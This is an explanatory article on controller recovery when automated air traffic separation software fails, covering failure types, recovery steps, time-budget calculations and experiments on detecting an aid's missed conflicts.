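# Controller recovery when automated separation assurance fails

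## What can fail, and what must the controller then do?

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart and keep traffic moving in order. Tower controllers handle the runways, approach controllers handle climbs and descents around airports, and en-route controllers handle the long middle of the flight. Part of their work, called separation assurance, is to find pairs of aircraft that are going to come too close and move one of them in time. Controllers do this today with some help from software. Researchers have also built automated separation assurance, in which software on the ground does both tasks in traffic too dense for a person to control unaided.

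Such software will sometimes fail, and the controller may then have to take over. Controller recovery means noticing the failure, understanding it, and restoring safe separation by other means. *Flight to the Future* (1997), a National Research Council study of human factors in air traffic control, argued for giving a person this job because nobody can build a complex system that never fails, automation was especially poor at detecting its own failures, and people adapt better to the unforeseen. These are good reasons to have a backup, but they leave open whether a controller who has been watching a machine can do the job.

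### The work of an en-route controller

An en-route centre divides its airspace into three-dimensional blocks called sectors, each with its own radio frequency. One controller or a small team works each sector. The radar display shows every aircraft as a symbol with a few lines of text giving its call sign, altitude and speed. As an aircraft nears the edge of a sector, the controller hands it over to the next sector and tells the crew to change frequency.

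Aircraft must stay at least a minimum distance apart, either horizontally or vertically. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Section 5. Radar Separation* sets the horizontal minimum at 5 nautical miles in most en-route airspace, 10 miles at or above 60,000 feet, and 3 miles in some designated areas up to 23,000 feet. The FAA's *Chapter 4. IFR* generally sets the vertical minimum at 1,000 feet at altitudes up to 41,000 feet and 2,000 feet above that.

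A conflict is a predicted breach of the minimum, and a loss of separation is an actual one. For two aircraft in straight and level flight, a conflict can be predicted from their relative position **d** and relative velocity **v**. They are closest after a time t = −(**d**·**v**)/|**v**|², and they are in conflict if they will then be less than 5 miles apart horizontally and less than 1,000 feet apart vertically. Suppose two airliners at the same height fly at 480 knots on tracks that cross at right angles, and will reach the crossing point together. The gap between them shrinks by about 11.3 miles a minute, so eight minutes before they lose separation they are still about 95 miles apart and do not look like an urgent problem. Climbing aircraft are harder to predict, since a small error in the rate of climb can put an aircraft at the wrong height when the paths cross.

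To resolve a conflict, the controller tells one pilot over the radio to change heading, altitude or speed, then listens for the pilot to repeat the instruction.

One person can do this for only a limited number of aircraft. The FAA sets a Monitor Alert Parameter for each sector, and traffic software alerts staff when it forecasts a sector load that needs attention. Under the FAA's *Section 9. Monitor Alert Parameter*, the number prompts action but is not a hard limit. Staff look at least an hour ahead and adjust the number for storms, turbulence or failed navigation aids. The older formula allowed 36 seconds of a controller's time per aircraft, so it divided the average minutes an aircraft spends in the sector by 0.6. A sector that takes twelve minutes to cross was therefore assigned 20 aircraft, enough to keep a controller who spends 36 seconds on each continuously busy. In 2018, the FAA's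 *N JO 7210.913 Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* replaced the formula with a workload model that the agency had developed with the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation.

Much of the interest in automation comes from this limit. In 1997, the National Research Council ruled out hiring more controllers and dividing the airspace into smaller sectors as a general alternative.

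### Three ways to divide the work

In the first arrangement, the controller separates aircraft manually. They scan the display, mentally project each aircraft's track, identify pairs that will come too close, choose a change and give the instruction by radio. Radar and radio can still fail, but the controller does not depend on software to assess conflicts.

In the second arrangement, aids warn or advise the controller. US en-route centres have a decision support tool that predicts each aircraft's path from its flight plan, its radar track, the forecast winds and the performance of its type, and uses these paths to predict conflicts. A red alert marks a predicted gap of 5 nautical miles or less and a yellow one a gap of between 5 and about 12, according to the FAA glossary entry reprinted in Angle of Attack's *FAR Decoded*. Under the FAA's *Chapter 13. Decision Support Tools*, the controller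 must actively scan for these alerts and evaluate each one. Other aids also help with the solution. Controllers at the Maastricht centre of EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, have had a tool called LORD since March 2024. It shows safe and unsafe actions on the display, according to the trade newsletter Momberger Airport Information, and the controller still chooses the action.

The third arrangement removes the controller from routine conflict resolution altogether. Homola, Prevot and colleagues (2010), in *A Controller-in-the-Loop Simulation of Ground-Based Automated Separation Assurance*, tested it at NASA's Ames Research Center. Ground automation detected and resolved both early and late conflicts, and alerted the controller to the situations it deferred. In this concept, the software sends its changes to the aircraft by data link, as digital messages instead of spoken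 instructions. In ordinary conflicts, the controller steps in only when the automatic change would cause an excessive delay or a drastic change of altitude. The pilots' duties stay the same.

NASA's timeline runs backwards from the predicted loss of separation:

- **Eight minutes or less.** The main resolver computes a new trajectory that clears the conflict and sends it to the aircraft. In the crossing example the two airliners are at most 95 miles apart.
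- **Below three minutes.** The conflict now counts as a short-term conflict, and the system alerts the controller. The airliners are about 39 miles apart.
- **90 seconds.** A separate tactical resolver, called TSAFE, sends one aircraft a turn. The gap is about 22 miles. The turn is open-ended: it keeps the pair apart for a few minutes while the main resolver looks for a complete new route.

A controller who wants to resolve a conflict before TSAFE does has at most 90 seconds. If the software first detects the conflict two minutes ahead, the controller has 30 seconds.

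The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), the sequel to the 1997 study, ranks these arrangements on a ten-level scale. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers options or a single suggestion, at level 7 it acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the person. The concept NASA's researchers were testing sits at about level 7 for routine conflicts, which goes against the panel's advice. The panel advised against going that far where the outcome is uncertain, and its example was a clearance that automation sends to an aircraft, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly.

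### What is in service in 2026

Controllers in the United States and at Maastricht work under the second arrangement, which retains much of the first. The third exists in simulators and prototypes.

Maastricht has gone furthest towards changing that. Its planned system, ARGOS, would propose the best conflict-free solutions to the controller and, in some conditions such as night traffic, carry them out alone, according to EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet*. Hendrickx's 2023 slides, *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, show a prototype. The software must keep a margin of 5 miles now, 6 miles at one minute ahead and 8 miles at eight minutes ahead. According to Hendrickx, handing functions to the machine bit by bit leads unavoidably through a stage where software makes most decisions and operators monitor it. Maastricht chose instead to automate basic traffic fully first and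 expand gradually from there, to avoid the monitoring stage. That stage is close to NASA's arrangement. Skipping it does not remove the need for recovery, since somebody must still take over the basic traffic if the software fails.

On 21 September 2026 the FAA launched SMART, an AI tool for planning traffic, at three airports around Washington, D.C., as WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reported. The controllers' union said it had no part in the design, testing or introduction. SMART serves traffic managers, who plan routes and schedules across the whole airspace, while controllers remain responsible for separating aircraft, as the head of the company building it explained in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026). Staff review its suggestions before anyone acts on them, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool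 in Washington airspace*. A bad plan from SMART would leave a controller with a crowded sector, and the controller would still have to find the conflicts in it.

### How automated separation assurance can fail

The word "failure" covers several quite different events, and they leave the controller with different evidence.

| Failure | What goes wrong | What the controller has to go on |
|---|---|---|
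| Total outage | A display, a resolver or a whole facility stops working | A blank or frozen screen, or an alarm |
| Missed conflict | The software finds no conflict where there is one, or finds it and neither shows nor resolves it | Only the two aircraft on the display |
| Late detection | The software first finds the conflict with a few minutes or less to go | An alert and little time |
| Wrong resolution | The new heading or altitude leaves the conflict in place or creates another | A change that looks routine |
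| Undelivered message | The data link loses the instruction, or it reaches the crew too late | An aircraft that stays on its old path |
| Slow degradation | A sensor or data feed gradually loses accuracy | Small discrepancies, none of them decisive |

The 1998 National Research Council report also sorts failures by four properties that affect how hard recovery is, including severity and time course. Severity is the effect on safety. A dead console light matters little, a dead radar display matters more, and a power cut to the whole facility is worse still. Time course can be abrupt, intermittent or gradual. Abrupt failures give no time to prepare but are easy to notice. Gradual failures may go unnoticed, and intermittent ones are hard to diagnose because the fault may be gone when someone looks for it.

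The third property, complexity, is whether one component fails or several do. Several can fail together from a common cause, such as a loss of power, or independently, which is extremely rare and very difficult to diagnose, partly because nobody expects it. The last property is existing conditions, which the panel illustrated by comparing a radar failure in a rush-hour sector with one in an empty sector at three in the morning.

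Applying the scheme to the third arrangement in the table shows that a less severe failure can be harder to notice. An outage is severe but obvious. A missed conflict may involve just one pair of aircraft, but there is no alarm, and everything else on the display keeps working normally. The existing conditions are also bad, because the system is installed to handle dense traffic.

A resolution can also be wrong when no component has failed. The panel described the crash of an Airbus A330 at Toulouse in June 1994. The autopilot was in the mode for levelling off at a chosen altitude, and its software had fixed the schedule of vertical speeds when that mode engaged. The crew was simulating an engine failure, but the software continued as though both engines were giving full power. The aircraft pitched up steeply, lost speed and crashed. By analogy, a resolver that uses a wrong weight or an old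 wind forecast can issue a faulty turn.

### The steps of recovery

Recovery has six steps: notice the failure, diagnose it, rebuild the traffic picture, choose an action, communicate it, and check that it worked. The 1998 panel called the time a response takes the recovery response time. Safety depends on how that compares with the time available. In practice the steps overlap, and a controller short of time may act before finishing the diagnosis.

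An invented case in NASA-style airspace shows what each step requires. One airliner cruises at 35,000 feet. Another is climbing towards its path at 1,000 feet a minute, with permission to continue to 37,000. Because of a faulty entry, the ground computer has 33,000 feet as the top of that climb, so the software computes a safe 2,000 feet between the two and raises no alert. The tactical resolver uses the same entry, so it sends no turn either. With the speeds and crossing angle of the earlier example, the two aircraft are about 28 miles apart when the climbing one passes 33,000 feet, two minutes before they lose separation.

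The only sign of the failure is an altitude readout that keeps rising when it should have stopped. To notice it, the controller has to be looking at that aircraft, among dozens, and know where it should have levelled off. The National Research Council panel put detecting unexpected, infrequent events first in its list of controllers' weaknesses and the tendency to see what one expects second.

The readout may mean that the crew has climbed through their assigned altitude, that the aircraft is reporting its height wrongly, or that the computer holds the wrong figure. In the first two cases, the controller should ask the pilot. In the third, the lack of an alert is not evidence that the aircraft is safe.

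The controller must now rebuild a picture of the traffic ahead of the climbing aircraft. That means finding the airliner at 35,000 feet, working out that the paths cross and when, and looking for other aircraft nearby, such as the slower one at 34,000 feet, seven miles ahead on the same route. A controller who has been handling this traffic by hand would probably know most of this already, but one who has been monitoring may have to read it off the display one aircraft at a time. Projecting trajectories forward and holding them in memory were the other two weaknesses on the panel's list.

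The controller must choose how to resolve the conflict. Levelling off at 34,000 feet would keep the climbing aircraft the required 1,000 feet below the cruising airliner, but it would then slowly catch up with the slower aircraft ahead. The controller also has little time to use this option, because the aircraft reaches 34,000 feet a minute after passing 33,000. Turning to pass behind the airliner avoids catching up with the slower aircraft but takes longer to open a gap. The panel thought controllers were very good at this kind of problem when they have accurate information that stays in view.

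The controller radios the crew to stop at 34,000 feet and waits for the pilot to repeat the instruction. If another call is in progress, the controller has to wait for it to finish. If the system has already moved the crew to the next sector's frequency, nobody answers, and the controller has to contact the neighbouring sector first.

The controller has to check that the altitude readout stops at 34,000 feet. Airliners also carry a collision avoidance system, but it may tell pilots to climb or descend only when a collision is well under a minute away, and the aircraft may already have lost separation by then. Once the climb stops, the controller slows the aircraft to keep its distance from the one ahead and corrects the altitude in the computer so that the resolver does not use the wrong figure to compute its next trajectory. The same cause may have produced other wrong altitudes, so until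 someone finds it, the controller has to check by eye every pair of aircraft for which the software shows no conflict.

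## How much time does a controller have to recover?

The controller in that example had two minutes between the first sign of a fault and the loss of separation. Whether two minutes is enough depends on how long the six steps take, and automation can change both the time available and the time required. In 1998 the National Research Council panel modeled recovery using these two times. The model contains no numbers, but some can be estimated from simple geometry and a few measured response times.

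### What automation does to the two times

The model is a diagram in which arrows lead from automation to intermediate variables, such as traffic density and the controller's skill, and from these to the two times. A plus sign on an arrow means that an increase in one factor increases the next, a minus sign means that it decreases the next, and a zero means that it has no effect.

The time available depends mainly on how dense the traffic is. The panel expected almost any automated tool to raise capacity, since that is one of the main reasons for introducing it. The effect on density was less certain, so its arrow is marked with both a plus (an increase) and a zero (no change). For example, software that spreads out a local bunch of aircraft can let more flights through without packing the sky more tightly overall. Automated separation assurance is meant for denser traffic, so the plus applies.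 Higher density gives the controller less time, because closely spaced aircraft lose separation sooner after something goes wrong. It also leaves fewer safe manoeuvres to choose from, or none if the spacing is tight enough.

A controller with less skill and less awareness of the traffic takes longer to respond. The panel expected the extra workload of monitoring denser traffic to reduce awareness. Complexity reduces awareness directly, and automation makes the pattern of traffic vary more from day to day by letting aircraft leave the standard airways for routes that suit them individually. Skill also declines when a machine takes over a task, although researchers knew little about how much controllers in particular would lose.

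Some of these effects can go in the opposite direction. Automating routine work can lower workload and free attention for following the traffic. Better displays can raise awareness, and the panel gave the example of one that projects each flight's path through space and time. The panel also described a mixed case, in which controllers who let software predict conflicts may get worse at projecting tracks in their heads but gain overall, because better information helps them solve conflicts. If the predictions fail, the controller loses that benefit and is left with the weaker skill.

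The panel then sketched both times against the level of automation. In the sketch, the time required rises and the time available falls as automation increases, so the margin for a safe recovery shrinks. The panel called the rising curve "plausible, but hypothetical" because it rested on the reasoning above and not on measurements of controllers. The panel also expected the time required to vary considerably with the controller's skill, help from colleagues, the difficulty of the problem, and whether the controller was expecting a failure.

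### How much time two aircraft leave

The time available is the easier of the two to calculate. Suppose two airliners are flying straight toward each other at the same altitude, each at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute. They close at 16 miles a minute and lose separation when they are 5 miles apart. The controller wants to turn one or both by an angle A.

Suppose two aircraft are flying head-on at the same speed, and one turns by an angle A when they are a distance D apart. Its path relative to the other turns by A/2, because its relative velocity is the sum of two velocities of equal size, one along its old direction and one along its new direction. The aircraft therefore pass each other at a distance of D sin(A/2). If both turn right by A, the relative path turns by A and the miss distance is D sin A.

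For a 30-degree turn to produce a 5-mile gap, D has to be 5/sin 15°, or 19.3 miles, if one aircraft turns, and 5/sin 30°, or 10 miles, if both do. These figures assume an instant turn. At one degree a second, the turn takes 30 seconds and has the same effect as an instant turn made 15 seconds after the start. This is exact when one aircraft turns, and the error in the miss distance is only about 0.05 miles when both do. The crew also needs time to respond, and 20 seconds from the start of the instruction to the start of the turn is a reasonable figure.

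| | One aircraft turns 30° | Both turn right 30° |
|---|---|---|
| Distance apart at which an instant turn would do | 19.3 miles | 10 miles |
| Time from there to loss of separation | 54 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Allowance for a gradual turn | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Crew delay | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Latest moment for the instruction | 89 seconds before loss | 54 seconds before loss |

The calculation ignores wind and speed changes, assumes that both crews respond at the same moment, and includes no margin. Each additional ten seconds of delay reduces the miss distance by about 0.7 miles if one aircraft turns, and by about 1.3 miles if both do.

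A sharper turn of 60 degrees by one aircraft moves the deadline only from 89 seconds before separation is lost to about 69, because the turn takes a full minute. A change of height can be quicker. An aircraft descending at 2,000 feet a minute descends 1,000 feet in 30 seconds, so with the crew delay the controller has to give the instruction about 50 seconds before separation is lost, plus a few seconds for the aircraft to build up its rate of descent. In dense traffic, however, another aircraft may already be at the lower altitude.

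These figures leave little margin in NASA's timeline, where TSAFE sends one aircraft a turn at 90 seconds. A controller who waits until TSAFE has failed to act is too late to keep this pair apart with a single 30-degree turn.

### How long people take

The 20 seconds for the crew agrees with recordings of real traffic. Lutz, Chatterji and Idris (2022), in *Characterization of Response Times based on Voice Communication and Traffic Surveillance Data*, matched controllers' radio calls to the tracks of aircraft arriving at Los Angeles. Pilots began to repeat an instruction about 0.6 seconds after it ended, but a turn did not show in the track data until about 17 seconds after the instruction ended, on average. Adding a few seconds for the instruction itself gives roughly 20. The turn was complete after about 69 seconds.

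Arrivals fly lower and slower than en-route traffic, but the few en-route response times available are similar. Krauth, Gaume and colleagues, in *A Methodology for Quantifying Response Times for Deconfliction Actions Through ATC Communications*, used radio calls and tracks from a Maastricht sector in August and September 2025. In two conflicts, the aircraft began to turn about 20 and 22 seconds after the instruction. One of these crews took 39 seconds to act on a later instruction to return to its route. The method could match only about two in five transmissions to a flight, so these are individual cases, not a distribution. Krauth and colleagues also cite a 2025 analysis by Wüstenbecker and colleagues, based on a dataset of roughly 830,000 clearances, in which the typical delay was 20 to 21 seconds and some crews took much longer. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN aviation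 agency, has assumed a more cautious 30 seconds in its collision risk models. Using that figure would move the two deadlines in the table to 99 and 64 seconds.

The best figures for controller response time come from two simulations, run in 1991 and 1992. The FAA was developing an aid that displayed one suggested manoeuvre whenever the radar system predicted a loss of separation. The aid had to allow for the delay before the aircraft started to move, so researchers measured how long controllers took to notice the suggestion, read it and decide that it was acceptable. *Controller Response to Conflict Resolution Advisory Prototype* (Cardosi, Warner and colleagues, 1992) timed three controllers from the Fort Worth en-route centre. The follow-up, *Controller Response to Conflict Resolution Advisory* (Cardosi, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues, 1992), timed eight controllers from the same centre in heavier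 traffic and combined the results with 80 recordings of real exchanges in which en-route controllers told pilots to manoeuvre to avoid traffic.

| What the researchers timed (seconds) | Cases | Mean | Median | 95th percentile | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller's decision, three controllers | 85 | 12.7 | 11 | 26 | 30.5 |
| Controller's decision, eight controllers | 156 | 17.7 | 16 | 30 | 71 |
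| Radio exchange, from the start of the instruction to the end of the pilot's correct reply | 80 | 10.9 | 9 | 22.5 | 40 |

The slower group misread about 2 per cent of the suggestions it evaluated, compared with 16 per cent in the first simulation. The researchers attributed part of the difference to the usual trade-off between speed and accuracy.

Cardosi and colleagues paired every decision time with every radio time and estimated that the decision and the radio exchange together took 28.6 seconds on average and 49 seconds at the 95th percentile. Based on expert opinion and a small informal study, they assumed that pilots start to manoeuvre by the time they finish replying. The recorded tracks suggest that the aircraft visibly turns some time after that, so the totals probably underestimate the time until the aircraft moves.

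In the head-on example, the 20-second crew delay already includes the radio exchange, so only the decision time has to be added. If the decision takes the average 18 seconds and one aircraft turns, the controller must start a little over 105 seconds before predicted loss. If both turn, the controller must give two instructions, and the second must wait about 11 seconds for the first exchange to finish. Because this delays only one of the two aircraft, it adds only about half that time to the total, which is a little over 75 seconds. With a 95th-percentile decision time, the totals rise to about two minutes if one aircraft turns and about 90 seconds if both do.

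Waiting for other calls to finish would add to all of these. According to an abstract in the FAA's *Aerospace Medicine Technical Reports*, nearly 8,000 transmissions at the five busiest approach control facilities in the contiguous United States lasted an average of 2.8 seconds, with 1.7 seconds of silence between them.

### Why the median is a poor guide

The National Research Council warned policy makers that a model built on median response times can have very different implications from one built on the longest times. Suppose the software first shows the head-on conflict 105 seconds before loss of separation, and the controller wants to turn one aircraft. The instruction must go out at least 89 seconds before loss of separation, which leaves 16 seconds to decide. The median response time in the larger simulation was also 16 seconds, so about half the instructions would go out too late.

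With a full two minutes' notice, the controller has 31 seconds to respond. The median response is comfortably within that limit, and the 95th percentile is barely within it. The slowest of the 156 responses took 71 seconds. At that speed, the instruction would go out 49 seconds before loss of separation, and the two aircraft would pass about 2.3 miles apart. Responses that slow are rare, but losses of separation are also supposed to be rare, so the slow responses matter most to safety.

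Designing for the slowest response also has a drawback, because the panel's model predicts that fewer conflicts can be solved as the time required goes up. Simulations of the FAA's aid showed this difficulty. After the first simulation, the researchers raised the delay that the software assumed between its suggestion and the aircraft's first movement from 24 seconds to 40, which left fewer manoeuvres that would still work. Controllers found no suggestion available for 28 per cent of alerts in the second simulation, against 11 per cent in the first. The longer delay was only part of the reason, because the second simulation also included more aircraft flying under visual rules, for which the aid often had no solution.

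### What the measurements leave out

The decision times from both simulations measure only how long controllers took to accept a solution that the computer had already worked out. Nobody timed how long controllers who rejected the computer's suggestion took to think of an alternative. Other features of the tests may have made the recorded times too long. The researchers deliberately made the traffic heavy, and they thought that controllers in the second simulation gave the suggestions low priority. In the first week of the earlier test, when using the aid was optional, controllers tended to resolve the conflict themselves and look at the suggestion afterwards if they had time.

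Some researchers have tried to calculate what the panel could only outline. *Human Cognition Modeling in Air Traffic Management Safety Assessment* (Blom, Daams and Nijhuis, 2001) presents a mathematical model of an en-route controller's cognitive performance for use in safety assessment. Such models need data on how quickly controllers react, which are hard to get from daily operations because, as Krauth and colleagues point out, recordings show when a controller gives an instruction but not when the controller recognised the conflict.

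Simulations can fix the starting point, but participants know that something unusual may happen. The National Research Council also raised this problem, noting that researchers have to work out how response times in an experiment would carry over to real operations, where a failure comes as a surprise. In the larger 1992 simulation, alerts came about 20 times an hour, so controllers had good reason to expect them. Even so, in 371 of the 1,411 alerts, they never mentioned that an alert was occurring.

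## Do controllers notice the automation's mistakes?

The response times in the previous section were all measured from an alert or a suggested turn on the screen. When software misses a conflict, nothing appears, and the controller has to find the two aircraft unprompted. To test whether controllers can do this, researchers have given them an aid that makes planned mistakes or had them watch traffic that somebody else keeps apart. In most of these experiments, the aid made its own misses harder to catch, though the size of the effect varied a good deal. Controllers can still do better with an aid that makes mistakes than with no aid.

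### Watching traffic that somebody else separates

In the 1990s, US planners proposed Free Flight, in which pilots would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft while controllers monitored them. In 2001, Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman of the Catholic University of America tested how this monitoring affects controllers. According to an unsigned online summary of their paper, *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, 14 certified controllers each worked a simulated sector with about 11 aircraft and with about 17. In half the runs they controlled the traffic, finding scripted conflicts and giving instructions to resolve them. In the other half they only watched, and clicked a button when they saw a conflict coming. The researchers used the same traffic for both roles but rotated the sector and changed the call signs, so any difference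 in performance should come from the role.

Controllers flagged a conflict 251 seconds ahead on average when they were in control and 197 seconds ahead when they were watching. The difference came from heavy traffic, where they gave almost two minutes less warning when watching. In moderate traffic, watching did not reduce their warning time. In the example of the climbing airliner, two minutes was all the time available.

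The controllers' role made no significant difference to how many conflicts they missed. They missed about 15 per cent in moderate traffic and 65 per cent in heavy traffic. One likely reason for the increase is that the number of aircraft pairs grows faster than the number of aircraft. Eleven aircraft make 55 pairs, while seventeen make 136. Controllers can rule out most pairs at a glance because the aircraft are at different heights or flying apart, but this is harder in Free Flight, which has no standard routes. Metzger and Parasuraman noted that the controllers had little experience of such airspace and that practice might reduce the drawbacks of monitoring.

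The experiment is only indirect evidence about automation, because the controllers were watching pilots separate themselves. Metzger and Parasuraman assumed that this was equivalent to watching software do it, since the controller lacks authority over separation in both cases. They did not test this assumption, and controllers may well trust software either more or less than they trust pilots.

In *Air Traffic Controller Performance and Workload Under Mature Free Flight* (2001), Duley, Masalonis and colleagues used the same two traffic levels in a sector with a radius of 50 miles. En-route controllers monitored four 30-minute scenarios. In some of them, one aircraft changed its height or speed on its own to avoid another, or two aircraft lost separation and a red circle appeared around each. Controllers again had difficulty detecting these events. The FAA's old formula would have allowed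 about 20 aircraft in a sector of that size, so 17 is not an extreme load.

### When an aid misses a conflict

In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005), experienced, fully qualified controllers worked simulated Free Flight traffic with and without an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. In the first experiment the aid was reliable, and it improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. In the second it was inaccurate, and controllers were better at detecting one particular conflict without the aid than with it. The comparison with manual work is useful because a low detection rate alone could simply mean that the conflict was hard to see. Because the result rests on one conflict, it may still depend partly on which conflict the researchers chose.

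In *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, Rovira and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar pattern in mixed traffic, where some aircraft manoeuvred freely and the controller was no longer responsible for them. With a reliable aid, controllers detected conflicts better and sooner than they did by hand. When the aid was imperfect, their performance fell significantly. Aids that tended to miss conflicts hurt performance marginally more than aids that tended to raise false alarms.

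An older experiment for the FAA found much less harm. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, expected students who had an aid to grow dependent on it over a session. They had 40 university students, none with air traffic training, monitor a simulated radar display for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths that did not cross. Occasionally two aircraft on the same path showed the same altitude, and the student had 90 seconds to notice. For half of the students, a message announced 22 of the 24 altitude matches. The aid did not announce the other two, both real conflicts, one in the first half-hour and one near the end. The other 20 students saw the same traffic without an aid.

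| | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|
| Early miss: detected by | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Early miss: average time to detect | 28.2 seconds | 14.1 seconds |
| Late miss: detected by | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Late miss: average time to detect | 26.0 seconds | 23.9 seconds |

Detection rates were almost identical, and Thackray and Touchstone concluded that the aid had not made the students less efficient at finding what it missed. On the early miss, however, the aided students took twice as long, a statistically significant difference. In the head-on example, fourteen extra seconds would reduce separation by about a mile if one aircraft turns. By the end of the session the gap had nearly closed because the unaided students had slowed down by about ten seconds, while the aided students were about as slow as before.

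The equal detection rates are also weak evidence. With 20 students in each group, the result for the late miss is compatible with the aid lowering detection by about 30 percentage points or raising it by about 20. The task was also simpler than real control, because the paths did not cross and only aircraft with matching altitude readouts could conflict.

Even so, these times can be compared with the example of the climbing airliner, where the controller had about 40 seconds to issue an instruction that would stop the aircraft at 34,000 feet. The aided students took 26 to 28 seconds on average just to notice a matching altitude on a display of 16 aircraft, even though they had been told to look for one.

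### When the advice is wrong

An aid can also detect a conflict but suggest a bad resolution. Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017), in *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control*, split 24 participants into medium-traffic and high-traffic groups. Each participant worked without an aid, with a reliable aid that suggested resolutions, and with an unreliable one. The two versions of the unreliable aid differed in how much time the participant had before a secondary conflict.

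The aid improved performance and reduced workload at both traffic levels without lowering situation awareness. These benefits held even when the aid was unreliable. Participants trusted the unreliable aid less but depended on it just as much, and their performance did not suffer.

This looks much better than the results for missed conflicts, perhaps partly because a suggestion names two aircraft and a manoeuvre, so the controller knows where to look. The favourable result also comes from an aid that only advises, whereas under NASA's arrangement a controller would have to pick the faulty change out of a stream of routine ones.

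### Why controllers miss what the aid misses

Researchers usually offer three explanations: the failures are too rare, the controller trusts the aid too much, or the controller is looking somewhere else.

There is some evidence that rarity matters. The students without an aid took an average of 19.8 seconds to find altitude matches in the first hour and 30.4 seconds in the second. Both groups also had to report when three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude, and they noticed this as quickly at the end as at the beginning. Long monitoring seems to hurt the detection of events that require comparing two pieces of information, but not of events that stand out on their own. Noticing a conflict that the automation missed requires such a comparison.

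Controllers can learn from false alarms in real operations not to expect a conflict. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a study from Cranfield University, examined 315 short-term conflict alerts that a control system for West African upper airspace generated over 11 months. Experts judged 313 of them false, leaving only two genuine alerts, and the causes included poorly aligned data from the sensors that track aircraft. The rarity of genuine alerts may also help explain why controllers in the FAA simulation described earlier never mentioned about a quarter of the alerts they received. It does not explain the results of the 2001 experiment, in which controllers knew that their task was to find conflicts but still missed most of them in heavy traffic.

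The second explanation is complacency, which means checking a machine too little because it usually works. If complacency builds up with experience of a reliable aid, the aided students should have fallen further behind during the session, but the gap narrowed. The aided students also rated their attention and effort about the same as the unaided students did, and found the Xs just as quickly, which suggests that they kept scanning the display. But a person can scan a screen and notice three Xs without comparing altitudes pair by pair, so the aided students may have stopped doing only the part of the work that the aid had taken over.

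The spread of response times supports a partial version of the complacency account. On the early miss, the standard deviation was about 7 seconds for unaided students and 19 seconds for aided students, whose times had a long tail of slow responses. Some aided students seem to have relied heavily on the aid while others hardly did, which the average doesn't show.

People's opinions of an aid are a poor guide to whether they check it. In Trapsilawati and colleagues' experiment, trust fell but dependence stayed the same. In Rovira and Parasuraman's study, controllers felt more confident of managing without the aid when it was imperfect, yet they still performed worse with it. Complacency about a machine also doesn't explain the delay in the 2001 experiment, which involved no machine.

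"Complacency" may be the wrong word for checking a reliable aid less often. If an aid finds 99 of every 100 conflicts, a controller who rechecks every pair of aircraft spends most of that effort confirming what the aid has already established, and has less attention left for radio calls, handovers and pilots' requests. Checking less may be a sensible use of limited attention until the aid fails.

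Eye-tracking studies are relevant to the third explanation. In *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014) tried to explain losses of separation over Sweden in 2011 and 2012 that occurred although the conflict detection tool was working as designed. They suggested that the time controllers spend looking at the possible conflicts the tool lists is time they can't spend searching the traffic for others. If so, a tool can reduce controllers' own search even when they don't trust it too much, because it gives them more to look at, and every false alarm takes up more of their time.

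The laboratory evidence is limited. Rovira and Parasuraman found no differences in eye movements towards the freely manoeuvring aircraft, which counts against the idea that an aid makes controllers look at them less. The test is weak because the controllers were not responsible for those aircraft.

Eye movements also can't fully show whether a controller has noticed a mistake, since a person can look straight at something and not take it in. Li and Li, in *Vigilant Air Traffic Control*, recorded the eye movements of 26 people in a simulated control task and used machine learning to separate three ways of missing a visual warning: not looking at it, looking without seeing it, and seeing it but misreading it. Each needs a different remedy. A brighter warning may help someone who never looked, but it does little for someone who saw the warning and misread it. Brighter warnings can't help when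 the software misses a conflict, because it then gives no warning.

### Why an imperfect aid can still help

An aid can make its own misses harder to catch and still improve the overall result. Suppose the aid finds a share *h* of all conflicts, and the controller acts on every alert and catches a share *q* of the conflicts the aid misses. Together they find *h* + (1 − *h*)*q*. In the experiment with the students, *h* was 22 out of 24, or 0.917, and *q* was 35 out of 40, or 0.875, which gives a combined share of 0.99. The unaided students detected 36 of the 40 events that the aid missed, or 90 per cent. If they did about as well on the other matches, the students with the aid would have detected a clearly larger share overall, even though they were no better at finding what the aid missed. With *q* at zero, the students with the aid would still have found 92 per cent.

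Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, tried to find out for the FAA how accurate an aid has to be before it helps. They collected 12 studies with 34 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. The tasks ranged from flying and driving to baggage screening and air traffic control. For each comparison they calculated an effect size *d*, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, so that a positive value means the aid helped. They then fitted a straight line to the results:

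*d* = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

Reliability here is the share of all cases that the aid gets right. The line crosses zero at 65 per cent, so an aid would tend to help above that level and hurt below it. In 2007, Wickens and Dixon put the threshold at 70 per cent, using a cruder measure of benefit and a partly different set of studies.

The threshold is much less certain than it looks. Reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in effect size. When Rein and colleagues resampled their data a million times, the 95 per cent interval for the threshold ran from 39 to 72 per cent. Only two of the 12 studies included cases in which the aid made performance worse, and without those two no threshold could be calculated. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks.

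Reliability is also a misleading measure when conflicts are rare. Suppose 100 pairs of aircraft pass through a sector and two of them are in conflict. Software that never raises an alert misses both conflicts but is still 98 per cent reliable. In one laboratory task in the FAA's collection, an aid with 95 per cent reliability found only 40 per cent of the targets.
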